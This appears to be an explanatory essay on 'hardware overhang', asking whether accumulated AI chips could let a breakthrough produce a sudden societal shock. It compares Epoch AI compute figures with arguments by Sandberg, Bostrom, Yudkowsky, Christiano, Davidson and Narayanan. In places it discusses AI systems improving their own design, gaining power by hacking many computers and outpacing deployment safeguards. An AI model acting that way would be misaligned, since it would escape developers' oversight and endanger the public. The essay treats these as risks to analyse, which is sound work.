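# Could accumulated AI compute lead to a sudden shock to society?

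## AI compute and the several meanings of "overhang"

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. The world's stock of these chips is growing several-fold a year, and some people who study AI make the sudden-release argument, that the stock itself is a danger. If researchers found a much better method for building AI, they could use the chips already in place instead of waiting for new factories or data centres. A far more powerful system could then be running on a large scale within weeks, before governments, companies or the developers' own safeguards had adjusted.

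The view that accumulated compute could cause a sudden shock has two main rivals. On the gradual-change view, each powerful system follows a slightly weaker one that people already use widely, so the effects build up over years. Other critics accept that a jump could happen but blame attempts to pause AI development, because chips keep piling up during a pause. People on all sides use "overhang" to mean at least four different things.

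### Counting chips

An AI chip is a processor designed to do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The unit of work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

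Most of the public figures on chips come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 trillion trillion operations. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would need about 29 days for a run of that size. Real clusters run slower than their rated speed, so the run would take longer.

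Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents instead of simply counting them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

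According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The combined capacity of the chips sold by then was also about 20 million H100-equivalents. The two totals match only by coincidence, because many of the chips are much slower than an H100 and the newest are more than twice as fast.

H100-equivalents measure the size of the compute stock well enough, but they are a less good guide to what it can do. They count only theoretical speed, while real work also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chips* (November 2026) reports that over a year, capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times, while capacity for running AI agents (systems that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times.

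### What the chips do all day

AI developers use chips for training, experiments, and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters using large amounts of data until the model performs well. Experiments are trial runs that help researchers decide what to train at full size, and many of them produce nothing useful. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a question or a computer program.

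Final training runs use a small part of an AI developer's compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. An H100 chip can run experiments, final training or inference, so its owner can change the split.

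A lot of AI compute also goes to systems other than chatbots and agents, including image generation models, biology models, and the recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

### A stock of capacity, not of work

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the best recent estimate of the world's total AI compute. By the end of 2025, buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents. Because chips take time to install, only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

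These figures are estimates based on company accounts, analysts and press reports, and most of Epoch AI's ranges for its chip figures span a factor of about two. The count covers only the five largest designers. It also includes chips that owners have since retired, though growth has been so fast that these hardly affect the total.

Steve Newman's essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, second quarter of 2026) gives two inconsistent figures for the growth of AI computing capacity. Newman wrote that capacity had grown by "a factor of 1000" since the beginning of 2022, and that installed capacity was doubling every seven months. Doubling every seven months from January 2022 to May 2026 gives a factor of only about 170. To grow by a factor of 1,000, capacity would have had to double roughly every five months.

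Both numbers have a weakness. The seven-month doubling time matches Epoch AI's estimate that the capacity sold each quarter has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Newman applied that rate to the total stock of capacity instead of quarterly sales, an easy mistake because Epoch AI's own summary describes it as growth in total available capacity. The factor of 1,000 probably rests on an artificially small starting point. Epoch AI's table begins in the first quarter of 2022 with fewer than 50,000 H100-equivalents, because it leaves out every chip sold earlier. By the end of 2025, the total was already about 430 times larger. The real multiple must be lower, since many AI chips were in use before 2022, but the table doesn't show how much lower.

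Newer data show slower growth. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when sales of the H100 took off, it grew about sixfold. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI projects that it will grow by a factor of two to three in 2026, to between 40 and 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. It bases this on rising spending and the falling cost of computation. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about a tenth of all the AI compute sold up to the end of 2025.

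Accumulating AI chips raises the rate at which computation can be done, but it doesn't store computation for later. Sixteen million H100-equivalents supply 384 million H100-hours a day, and any hours that go unused are lost. The sudden-release argument is therefore half right to picture this stock as stored fuel. A closer comparison is a fleet of lorries, whose idle days cannot be recovered. A breakthrough would change what the chips do from then on, but it would not release any saved-up computation.

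A breakthrough could use busy chips as well as idle ones, if the new work pays better and owners can move the chips to it. The quantity to watch is therefore divertible compute, the part of the stock that owners could move to a new use within weeks. Demand in 2026 has been strong enough to keep old and new chips busy, but that does not establish how much of their current work could be displaced.

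Chips also age. Epoch AI calculated a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) trained on that chip. Older chips remain useful for other work. Newman noted that H100 rents had been falling but began to rise sharply in 2026 because there was enough demand to use every available chip. Still, "accumulated" compute is mostly compute bought in the last twelve months, because a stock that triples in a year is two-thirds new at the end of it.

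### Getting more out of the same chips

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance, and it rises as researchers find better methods. Suppose a new method trains an equally good model with a tenth of the compute. The 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would then take about three days, or it could still take 29 days but use only 10,000 chips, freeing the remaining 90,000 for other work.

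A single overall rate of progress is hard to give because a cheaper way to train a model may not make it any cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running language models at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Only a small part of that fall comes from better hardware, since the computation that a dollar buys has grown by about a third per year. Better methods and smaller models must account for much of the rest, perhaps along with thinner profit margins.

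More chips and better methods both let AI developers do more, but better methods can be deployed faster. A new chip has to be manufactured, shipped to a data centre and connected to power. A better method is software, so its owner can install it on thousands of existing chips once the code is rewritten and tested. The sudden-release argument depends on this difference in speed.

### Four things called "overhang"

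*Hardware overhang* (2018), a short entry by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, defines the sense closest to that argument. It applies the term to a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. As soon as there is one such system, there are probably a great many. If the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, the first powerful AI stays rare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the phrase earlier, in *Superintelligence* (2014), when he discussed how quickly human-level AI might be followed by something much stronger.

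The number of copies of a human-level system that could run at once depends on how much compute each copy needs. As a hypothetical example, 16 million H100-equivalents could run 1.6 million copies if each needed ten H100-equivalents, but only 16 copies if each needed a million.

"Enough hardware" has no meaning unless a method is specified. With a sufficiently good method, a human-level system might need very little computing power, in which case the world would have been in a hardware overhang for decades without anybody noticing. A more careful claim is that there is a real chance researchers will soon find a method that needs far less compute than somebody could devote to it. This claim is still meaningful, although it is imprecise because nobody knows which discoveries are close.

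Some forecasters prefer to use "compute overhang" only for training. In their sense, an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly make the largest training runs much larger just by putting more chips and money into one run, without any new discovery. This sense matters most for arguments about pausing.

"Overhang" can also mean the gap between the intelligence that the first human-level system gets from its compute and what better methods could get from the same compute. This gap could be large because the system's builders will probably have used crude methods. The system itself might help find better ones.

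Existing models can often do more than people use them for, or are allowed to use them for. This gap, called a capability overhang, is the last sense of the term, and it requires no new methods or chips.

| Meaning | What already exists | What is missing | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips ready before the software (AI Impacts, Bostrom) | Chips to run many powerful systems | The software | Hardware overhang |
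| Training runs that could quickly grow | Chips and money for much larger runs | A decision to use them on one run | Room to scale up training |
| Methods that could improve after the first human-level system | A working system with crude methods | Better methods for the same compute | Room to improve methods |
| Unused abilities of existing models | Trained models | Users, products or permission | Capability overhang |

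People use the word even more loosely. The overhang in the title of Second Thoughts' essay is a stock of ingredients that were available before ChatGPT appeared in 2022: chip factories that could switch to AI chips, vast amounts of digital text, and office work that had already moved onto computers. The "crunch" is the shortage that followed, as demand for compute exceeded supply. Such a crunch can exist alongside a hardware overhang. Even if every chip in the world were busy, the chips could be switched to a far better use if one turned up tomorrow.

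### Deployment safeguards

In some capability overhangs, people lack only permission to use the capability, and that permission is largely up to the developer. Deployment safeguards are measures that limit what people can do with a released model, and on what scale.

Access rules determine who may use a model. According to Second Thoughts, in spring 2026 Anthropic's own engineers could use Claude Mythos, the company's best model, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity. A misuse classifier is a second, smaller program that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones, such as a request for help in growing a pathogen. Monitoring detects patterns across many requests, such as one customer probing hundreds of company networks in a night. In a staged release, the developer might start with a few hundred testers, then add business customers, and open the model to the public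 some months later if nothing alarming has turned up. A developer that runs the model in data centres under its control can also withdraw it, most simply by switching it off.

All of these measures assume that the developer controls access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy, and there is no central way to turn off all the copies.

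## The case that a breakthrough could put existing compute to sudden use

Deployment safeguards take time to build and adjust. According to the sudden-release argument, developers and governments may not get that time, because a powerful new system could be running in very large numbers soon after somebody finds out how to build it. Versions of the argument date back to at least 2010 and differ on why so many chips would already be available.

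### Slow ideas and fast computers

An early version of this case appears in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), by Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford. They examined a popular forecast that cheap computers would exceed the human brain's processing power within a few decades. Human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades, so it would probably exist before 2060.

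The weak step in this argument is the assumption that fast computers will lead to clever software. Sandberg (2010), summarizing a talk in *Why early singularities are softer*, noted that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. He suggested that AI may depend on rare ideas that come one after another, and that each experiment may have to finish before the next can start. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people do in ten.

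Sandberg then considered how much hardware would exist when the first human-level AI ran. If AI is limited by hardware, researchers will build the first such system as soon as they can get enough computing power, on roughly the largest computer of the day. They will have little left for a second copy, and further progress will have to wait for better machines. If AI is limited by ideas, hardware will have kept improving for years after it was good enough, so whoever finds the last missing idea can run many copies at once, or one copy very fast.

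Suppose, for illustration, that a human-level system needs a billion-dollar computer today and that the price of computing halves every two years. If researchers find the key idea today, a billion dollars buys enough computing to run one copy, but if they find it in 20 years, the same money runs about 1,000. Sandberg concluded that AI would arrive more abruptly if it came late than if it came early, when its arrival would be gentle. He found it "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity" (a singularity is a period of runaway improvement in AI).

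Sandberg also expected an abrupt arrival to go badly. After years of disappointment, most societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the systems docile, and the advantage of being first would tempt them to cut corners on safety. He saw no easy remedy, because few people will pay for protection against something that looks unlikely.

Salamon (2011), from the same institute, put more weight on speed. Brains run at a fixed rate, while software runs faster on faster hardware, so if software were the last missing piece, an AI might think far faster than humans from the start. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called this surplus of hardware a "computing overhang". They imagined AI copies soon outnumbering people and perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster. They listed AI's ability to improve its own design as a separate danger,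 so a large stock of chips could bring a sudden change even if no AI ever improved itself.

AI development since 2010 has looked more like Sandberg's gentle case. Developers have built each generation of models with about as much compute as they could afford, and much of the improvement came from buying more. Anyone who makes the argument today needs another reason to expect spare chips to be available when powerful AI arrives.

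### Why would the chips still be unused?

*Superintelligence 6* (2014), the notes and discussion of an online group that read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* together, describes his formula for how fast a system becomes more intelligent. The rate equals optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. If the effort doubles while the difficulty halves, progress becomes four times as fast. A hardware overhang lowers the difficulty, because adding existing chips is easier than having a new idea. *Superintelligence 6* reports that Bostrom thought a fast or medium-speed climb from human-level AI to superintelligence was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one.

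The group's organiser was not persuaded. One participant asked why a project would not have bought more hardware long before its AI reached human level, if that hardware was cheap, useful and available. Another suggested that the right method might not work at all until its last piece was in place, so extra hardware would not have helped earlier. But that reply works only if the method appears in a single step, and the hardware doesn't explain why it would. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes a similar point about data, arguing that an AI's ability to absorb a library in days matters only if people quickly discover how to build such an AI.

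I would put the result like this: unused chips can make a jump larger, but they don't make one happen.

### Chips that training leaves free

devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong under a pseudonym, gave a reason that doesn't depend on decades of slow software. Training a language model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. When the training run ends, the same chips can run copies of the finished model, about a million of them by devrandom's estimate. The post applies this to AGI, an AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. "A single AGI may be able to replace one human worker, presenting minimal risk," devrandom wrote, but a million working together might amount to a superintelligence. Since the copies would be identical, anything that one learned could go to all of them as a software update.

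devrandom allowed for two ways in which the overhang could turn out smaller. Groups of weaker models might reach human level together before any single model did, at a higher cost in hardware. A new kind of method might also need a smaller training cluster, which would leave fewer chips free at the end. In a later comment, devrandom thought that OpenAI's "O" series had made a large overhang less likely. These models spend much more compute on each answer, so the first AGI might be expensive to run, with "much less overhang".

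The smaller training cluster matters less than devrandom's post implies. It reduces the number of copies that the developer can run on its own training chips, but copies could still run on the rest of the world's chips. The compute needed to run each copy matters more. If a method let developers train AGI with little compute but each copy took a lot of compute to run, there would be few copies anywhere.

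### The step from chimpanzee to human

Another version of the argument expects a jump soon after the first powerful AI appears, even if that AI uses most of the world's compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They were answering people who wanted to advance AI quickly so that the smartest systems would always need a large share of the available chips.

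Yudkowsky and Soares replied that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next but quick on the scale of evolution, and other animals could not adapt to what followed. In the same way, an AI that filled a large part of the world's data centres might be just clever enough to find much better algorithms and chip designs. The compute that had run one such system might then run a thousand, each thinking far faster than people. They see plenty of room for such efficiency gains, because a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a human body uses about as much as a large light bulb.

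Yudkowsky had already proposed a mechanism for the evolutionary step in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). He guessed that one improvement in our ancestors' brains had made the next more useful. A better model of other minds might have led to a better model of one's own, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals and so favoured still better brains. This could have happened without natural selection speeding up, as long as it reached a point where one gain was close to the next.

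He acknowledged that this is only a single case, from "an optimization process very different from human thought", and that the fossil record doesn't show the order of events. Humans and chimpanzees diverged a few million years ago, so the example shows that intelligence can pull ahead quickly compared with the evolution of other species, but not that AI could pull ahead within weeks. To pull ahead that fast, the AI would have to find its improvements quickly, and they would have to work on existing chips.

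### Five premises

The strongest form of the sudden-release argument puts these versions together. Its conclusion is that a breakthrough could shock society within weeks, and it rests on five premises:

1. The stock of chips is large compared with what powerful AI needs, both to build a system and to run enough copies of it to matter.
2. Owners can switch the chips to the new use within weeks. The method has to run well on chips that engineers designed for today's methods, and owners have to be willing to displace the work that those chips do now.
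3. The missing method can arrive abruptly, before developers have collected most of its benefit in smaller steps.
4. The effects spread faster than institutions such as companies, courts, regulators and hospitals can adapt.
5. Nothing in place when the system comes out limits the scale of its use or prevents its misuse.

The older texts argue for some of these premises and assume others. Sandberg argued that hardware would be plentiful and that the last idea needed would arrive abruptly, and he expected society to be unprepared. Muehlhauser and Bostrom defended something close to the fifth premise, arguing that if one team safely confined a powerful AI, other teams would probably be close behind and might be less careful. The premise that existing compute could be switched to a new use within weeks gets the least attention. Writers who pictured general-purpose computers had little reason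 to question it, but specialised chips, customer contracts and the need to rewrite code could all cause delay.

All five have to hold. If one fails, the sudden shock to society drops out, although something serious can remain:

| If this turns out to be false | What could still happen |
|---|---|
| Chips are plentiful compared with the need | A few costly copies exist at first, and their number grows as companies build chips or make the method cheaper |
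| Owners can switch the chips within weeks | A large change over months or years, with some warning while owners convert their data centres |
| The method can arrive abruptly | A change that may be just as large in total, spread over years, as on the gradual-change view |
| Effects outrun institutions | A sudden jump inside AI companies, which other people feel later and unevenly |
| Nothing limits scale or misuse at release | A sudden jump in what developers possess, of which the public gets a restricted part |

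Anthropic's limits on outside use of Claude Mythos are a mild precedent for the last row. Under such limits, the danger comes instead from theft, leaks and the developer's own use of the system.

An argument with five necessary premises is weaker than it sounds when told as a story. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the result is 59 per cent, so small differences of opinion about each premise can change the conclusion a lot. The calculation leaves out other routes to a shock, such as people suddenly finding a dangerous use for an existing model, and 17 per cent would still be a high chance of a disaster.

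### Is the stock like stored fuel?

Accumulated AI chips are like dry wood in a forest. The more wood has built up, the more damage a fire does, whatever lit it. Similarly, a small research team might find a method whose immediate effects depended mostly on how many chips other people had already bought for other purposes.

Computation does not use up chips the way a fire uses up fuel. The same chips could do the same work the next day, so a shock from new uses of compute would not end by exhausting its supply. Ordinary use does not make the stock of chips safer either. Running chatbots on every chip in the world for a year would not reduce what those chips could do with a better method.

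Developers can narrow the gap between the methods they have and the better ones they could find. An improvement they discover and apply this year can't add to a later jump. This is the closest thing in AI to the controlled burns foresters use to clear dry wood, and it's also why the reading group doubted that much hardware would be left to exploit.

Unused chip-hours also can't be stored the way fuel can, so a later breakthrough would cause a larger jump only if the number or quality of chips keeps rising.

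A third difference is that fire spreads without anybody's permission, while a chip runs what its owner, or a customer renting it, chooses to run. A few large companies own much of the stock, and each would have to decide to move its chips away from paying work. Governments would therefore have only a few companies to deal with. The need for each company to decide offers less protection if the companies are racing one another, since they could all make the same decision in the same week.

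### Is it like a nuclear pile?

Yudkowsky's preferred comparison is with Chicago Pile-1, the stack of uranium and graphite in which Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splittings each splitting causes.

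If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. One splitting leads to k more, then k², then k³, for a total of 1/(1 − k). That total is 100 splittings when k is 0.99 and about 1,700 when k is 0.9994. At k = 1 the sum has no limit. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006 that afternoon, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold. The intensity would have levelled off if k had been 0.9994, about a tenth of one per cent lower.

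The nuclear pile is a good counterexample to the idea that a slightly weaker predecessor guarantees a gentle change. An hour before it went critical, the pile was almost critical and had done nothing remarkable. Small, steady additions can lead to quite different behaviour.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, though, a neutron corresponds to an improvement in an AI that works on its own design, and k is the number of further improvements that each one sets off. A data centre full of chatbots has no such factor, so doubling its chips doubles the number of chatbots without crossing any threshold. The pile therefore illustrates the software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI methods, and is relevant to accumulated compute only to the extent that more chips contribute to that loop.

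Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact even there. Neutrons split one atom after another in the same way, but each improvement to a program has to be a new one. Discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out, which would lower k and could end a promising chain, or one insight may lead to many others and raise k. In Fermi's pile, k hardly depended on the number of neutrons, so he could calculate it.

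A commenter on the 2008 post argued that the example favours whoever has a tested model and a precise forecast, as Fermi did, and that Yudkowsky had not offered such a model. Yudkowsky and Soares now emphasise Fermi's knowledge. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, also on their book's website, lists what the experiment lacked, including a containment building and a site outside a major city. They argue that Chicago was safe because Fermi understood the reaction, and that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. He knew that a k about 0.65 per cent higher would have made the difference between a controllable reactor and an explosion, and he stopped well short of it.

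That last point is fair. If nobody can calculate where a threshold lies, nobody can rule out that it is close, but the example of the pile gives no reason to think that it is. The history is also a little more reassuring than the lesson drawn from it. Before the pile went critical, the reaction levelled off at a higher point each time Fermi withdrew the control rod further, so people who knew how to read the instruments had warning.

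### A forecast with a date

The sudden-release argument rarely comes with a date, but the investment bank Morgan Stanley came close to giving one in March 2026. It expected a transformative leap in AI in the first half of the year and warned that most of the world was not ready, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026*. The bank attributed the expected leap to an unprecedented accumulation of compute at the leading American AI developers.

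The bank's argument sounds like the one in this section but relies on a different mechanism, in which developers make training runs larger without any new method. Its researchers cited Elon Musk's belief that using ten times as much compute in training doubles a model's "intelligence", and said that scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's compute and its performance, still supported this belief.

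Taken literally, Musk's rule also describes a fairly smooth process. If a tenfold increase in compute doubles intelligence, a threefold increase, like that in the world's stock during 2025, raises it by about 39 per cent. A leap would require a developer to make its biggest run many times larger in one step. Even then, the result would depend on what doubling "intelligence" means, since it has no agreed unit.

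No known method took over the world's existing chips in the first half of 2026. Developers produced stronger models, including Claude Mythos, but stronger models had been arriving every few months for years, and Lichtenberg reported no score or event that would distinguish the predicted breakthrough from the next model. The forecast was therefore too vague to count as a success or a clear failure. It also relied on larger training runs, so its outcome is almost no evidence about whether a new method could put old chips to sudden use.

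In the same report, Morgan Stanley forecast that the United States would fall 9 to 18 gigawatts short of the power that AI data centres would need through 2028, a deficit of 12 to 25 per cent. If that is right, new chips may have to wait for electricity, which would give a developer with a better method more reason to take over chips that are already running.

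## The case that change will be gradual

A developer that took over chips in use elsewhere to run a better method would gain much less if those chips were already running something nearly as good. Supporters of the gradual-change view expect that they would be, and they make three separate claims. The first is that capabilities rise smoothly, so each system is only a little better than the one before. The second is that deployment spreads slowly, because organisations take years to change how they work. The third is that society adapts along the way, so people face each new system having learned from the last.

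Any of these claims could be true without the others. Capabilities could rise smoothly and still too fast for anyone to adapt, while a sudden advance in a laboratory might take a decade to reach hospitals. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), argues that capabilities will rise smoothly but expects weaker systems to have enormous effects. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that deployment will be slow and that adaptation will take a good deal of public investment.

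### A weaker system comes first

Christiano made his case in *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 post that revisited older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an article about a later debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence.

The argument is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so somebody usually builds it first, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much. Powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. Christiano thought the history of technology supported this pattern well, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

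Financial incentives make the pattern likely. Suppose a developer could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum would probably have been enough to train an AI capable of transforming the economy. Whoever trained it would have made extraordinary profits during those six months, so it would be strange if nobody had tried.

The same reasoning applies to chip owners. Suppose a chip earns $2 an hour running chatbots, and a new kind of AI could one day earn $200 an hour on it. If the new kind improves step by step, at some point it will earn $3, and owners will start moving chips to it. By the time the $200 version exists, many chips may be running a $100 version, so the last step doubles their earnings instead of multiplying them by 100. These figures are invented, but they show how earlier systems could close most of the gap between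 what the chips earn and what they could earn, even though all the chips are still there.

In a 2019 online forum debate on this point, one participant contrasted a hardware overhang with an AI that gains power by hacking. Hacking may have a threshold beyond which one break-in leads to others until the AI controls many computers, but the participant saw no such threshold for spare hardware. They argued that before any AI became powerful by exploiting the surplus, another with somewhat worse algorithms or training data would have exploited it less well.

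The other participant replied that the earlier AI must come either before or after the conceptual breakthrough. If it comes before, it lacks the insight needed to exploit the hardware, and if it comes after, its arrival is the sudden jump.

That reply is a good one, but it depends on a breakthrough being complete on the day it happens. A new method can work badly at first. If its first version earned $3 an hour on the chip in the example, the surplus would shrink gradually even though the insight had been sudden. If it earned $150, little surplus would remain. The disagreement is therefore about how good the first working version would be and how long the improvements would take, which past discoveries can help answer. Plentiful compute weakens the case for gradual change, because developers could use it to test hundreds of variants at once and improve the method quickly.

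### Does a slightly weaker system have a slightly weaker effect?

Christiano also responded to Yudkowsky's argument that the step from chimpanzee to human proves intelligence can increase suddenly. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for general usefulness or the ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make every AI system as useful as they can, so a chimpanzee-level AI would be very different from a chimpanzee.

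Yudkowsky replied in a 2021 debate that a system can contain nearly all of its successor's technology and have almost none of the successor's effect. He could think of no forerunner of Bitcoin that had 95 per cent of its ideas and did a tenth of its business. He also expected laws and bureaucracy to hold back the weaker systems. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when approval takes most of a year, and an AI that could build houses can't do so where planning law forbids it. On this account, the weaker systems barely change the economy, and the decisive one arrives in a world much like today's.

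Slow deployment is therefore a problem for Christiano's argument. The surplus of compute shrinks only if somebody profits from the weaker system. Developers could still use that system for their own research without a regulator's approval, but that is a much narrower use than transforming the economy.

Neither man claimed to be certain that change would be gradual. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds none of the arguments for a large jump convincing but treats the question as open.

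### Gradual can still be fast

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy's output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19 per cent, whereas at 3 per cent it takes about 23 years. AI Impacts compares this definition with Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom would therefore class many of Christiano's slow takeoffs as moderate.

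*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, points out that even smooth progress in AI could fail Christiano's test, because AI might have no major effect on the economy until it was close to transforming it. A reply to the post gives an example in which AI can do any work people can, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output then first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to match human output, which had also grown, so world output had already doubled once, as the test requires.

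If AI output grows more than threefold a year, a one-year doubling of total output can come before any four-year doubling. At tenfold growth, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Threefold is not a high threshold, since the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and methods were also improving.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using economic growth to measure how fast AI takes off. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, avoids the problem by measuring what AI could do. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020.

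"Readily" means that organisations could make the switch profitably, and within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to replace every person doing those tasks, so the measure depends on both the compute stock and how capable the AI is. Davidson admitted that the 20 per cent starting point was fairly arbitrary. He estimated that AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

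The model's main quantity is effective compute, which is the compute in the largest training run adjusted for better methods:

effective compute = quality of methods × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

If methods become ten times as efficient, a training run of the same size has ten times the effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of one able to do 20 per cent of them. He considered anything from about 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

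He then estimated how quickly developers would cross that gap. In a simple version of the model, where AI doesn't speed up its own development, crossing it takes eight years. Effective compute in the largest training run grows about fivefold a year at first, then about two-and-a-half-fold once developers can't keep raising the share of the world's chips that goes into one run. The full model adds AI's effects on software and chip research and on the money available, which cuts the time to five years. Davidson also ran many simulations with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The median time was about three years, partly because the gap was smaller in many of those simulations and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

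| Chance that the crossing takes less time than this | Simulation | Davidson's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20 per cent | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50 per cent | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80 per cent | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90 per cent | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson's own range is wider because he allowed for sudden jumps that the model can't represent and delays that it ignores. He gave a 3 per cent chance that the crossing would take about five weeks or less. He also expected AI to become far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks within a year of the end point.

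In the model, effective compute rises without sudden jumps. A ten-thousandfold rise over five years averages 17 per cent a month, and no single month need look like a break with the one before. But effective compute would grow about 40-fold in the two years a government might take to pass a law. Astral Codex Ten compared this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski down. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes it as "continuous, but fast".

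Accumulated chips matter in this model too. Davidson found that crossings of under a year came mostly from small gaps combined with plenty of room to scale up training. A month-long run the size of Grok 4's would use well under 1 per cent of the computing capacity running at the end of 2025, and using all of that capacity for the month would make the run about 160 times larger. In theory, that increase would cover more than half of Davidson's gap on a logarithmic scale, though no developer controls every chip and one run could hardly use them all.

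For this question, the model's weakest point is its assumption that better algorithms only reduce the compute needed and that capabilities improve continuously with research effort. Astral Codex Ten noted that Yudkowsky's side instead expects a new kind of AI that works so much better than today's that calculations about compute no longer apply. Davidson acknowledged that he had mostly left this possibility out. The model therefore can't count as evidence against a conceptual breakthrough, though it does support the claim that the public could have very little time even without one.

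### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor instead place the delay after the discovery. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their four steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to make full use of them. Later steps depend on earlier ones, and experience from real use informs further research.

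Each step from invention to adaptation has its own speed. Narayanan illustrated the steps with software in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference. Large language models were the invention, an AI code editor was a product, and individuals building simple apps with it were early adopters. Adaptation might eventually mean extremely personalised software.

Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" here does not mean unimportant. They expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades, with no single moment when everything changes. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that no capability threshold has special significance and that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world. *At a glance*, a list of their essays up to August 2026, still gives the absence of such a threshold as part of their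 basic framework.

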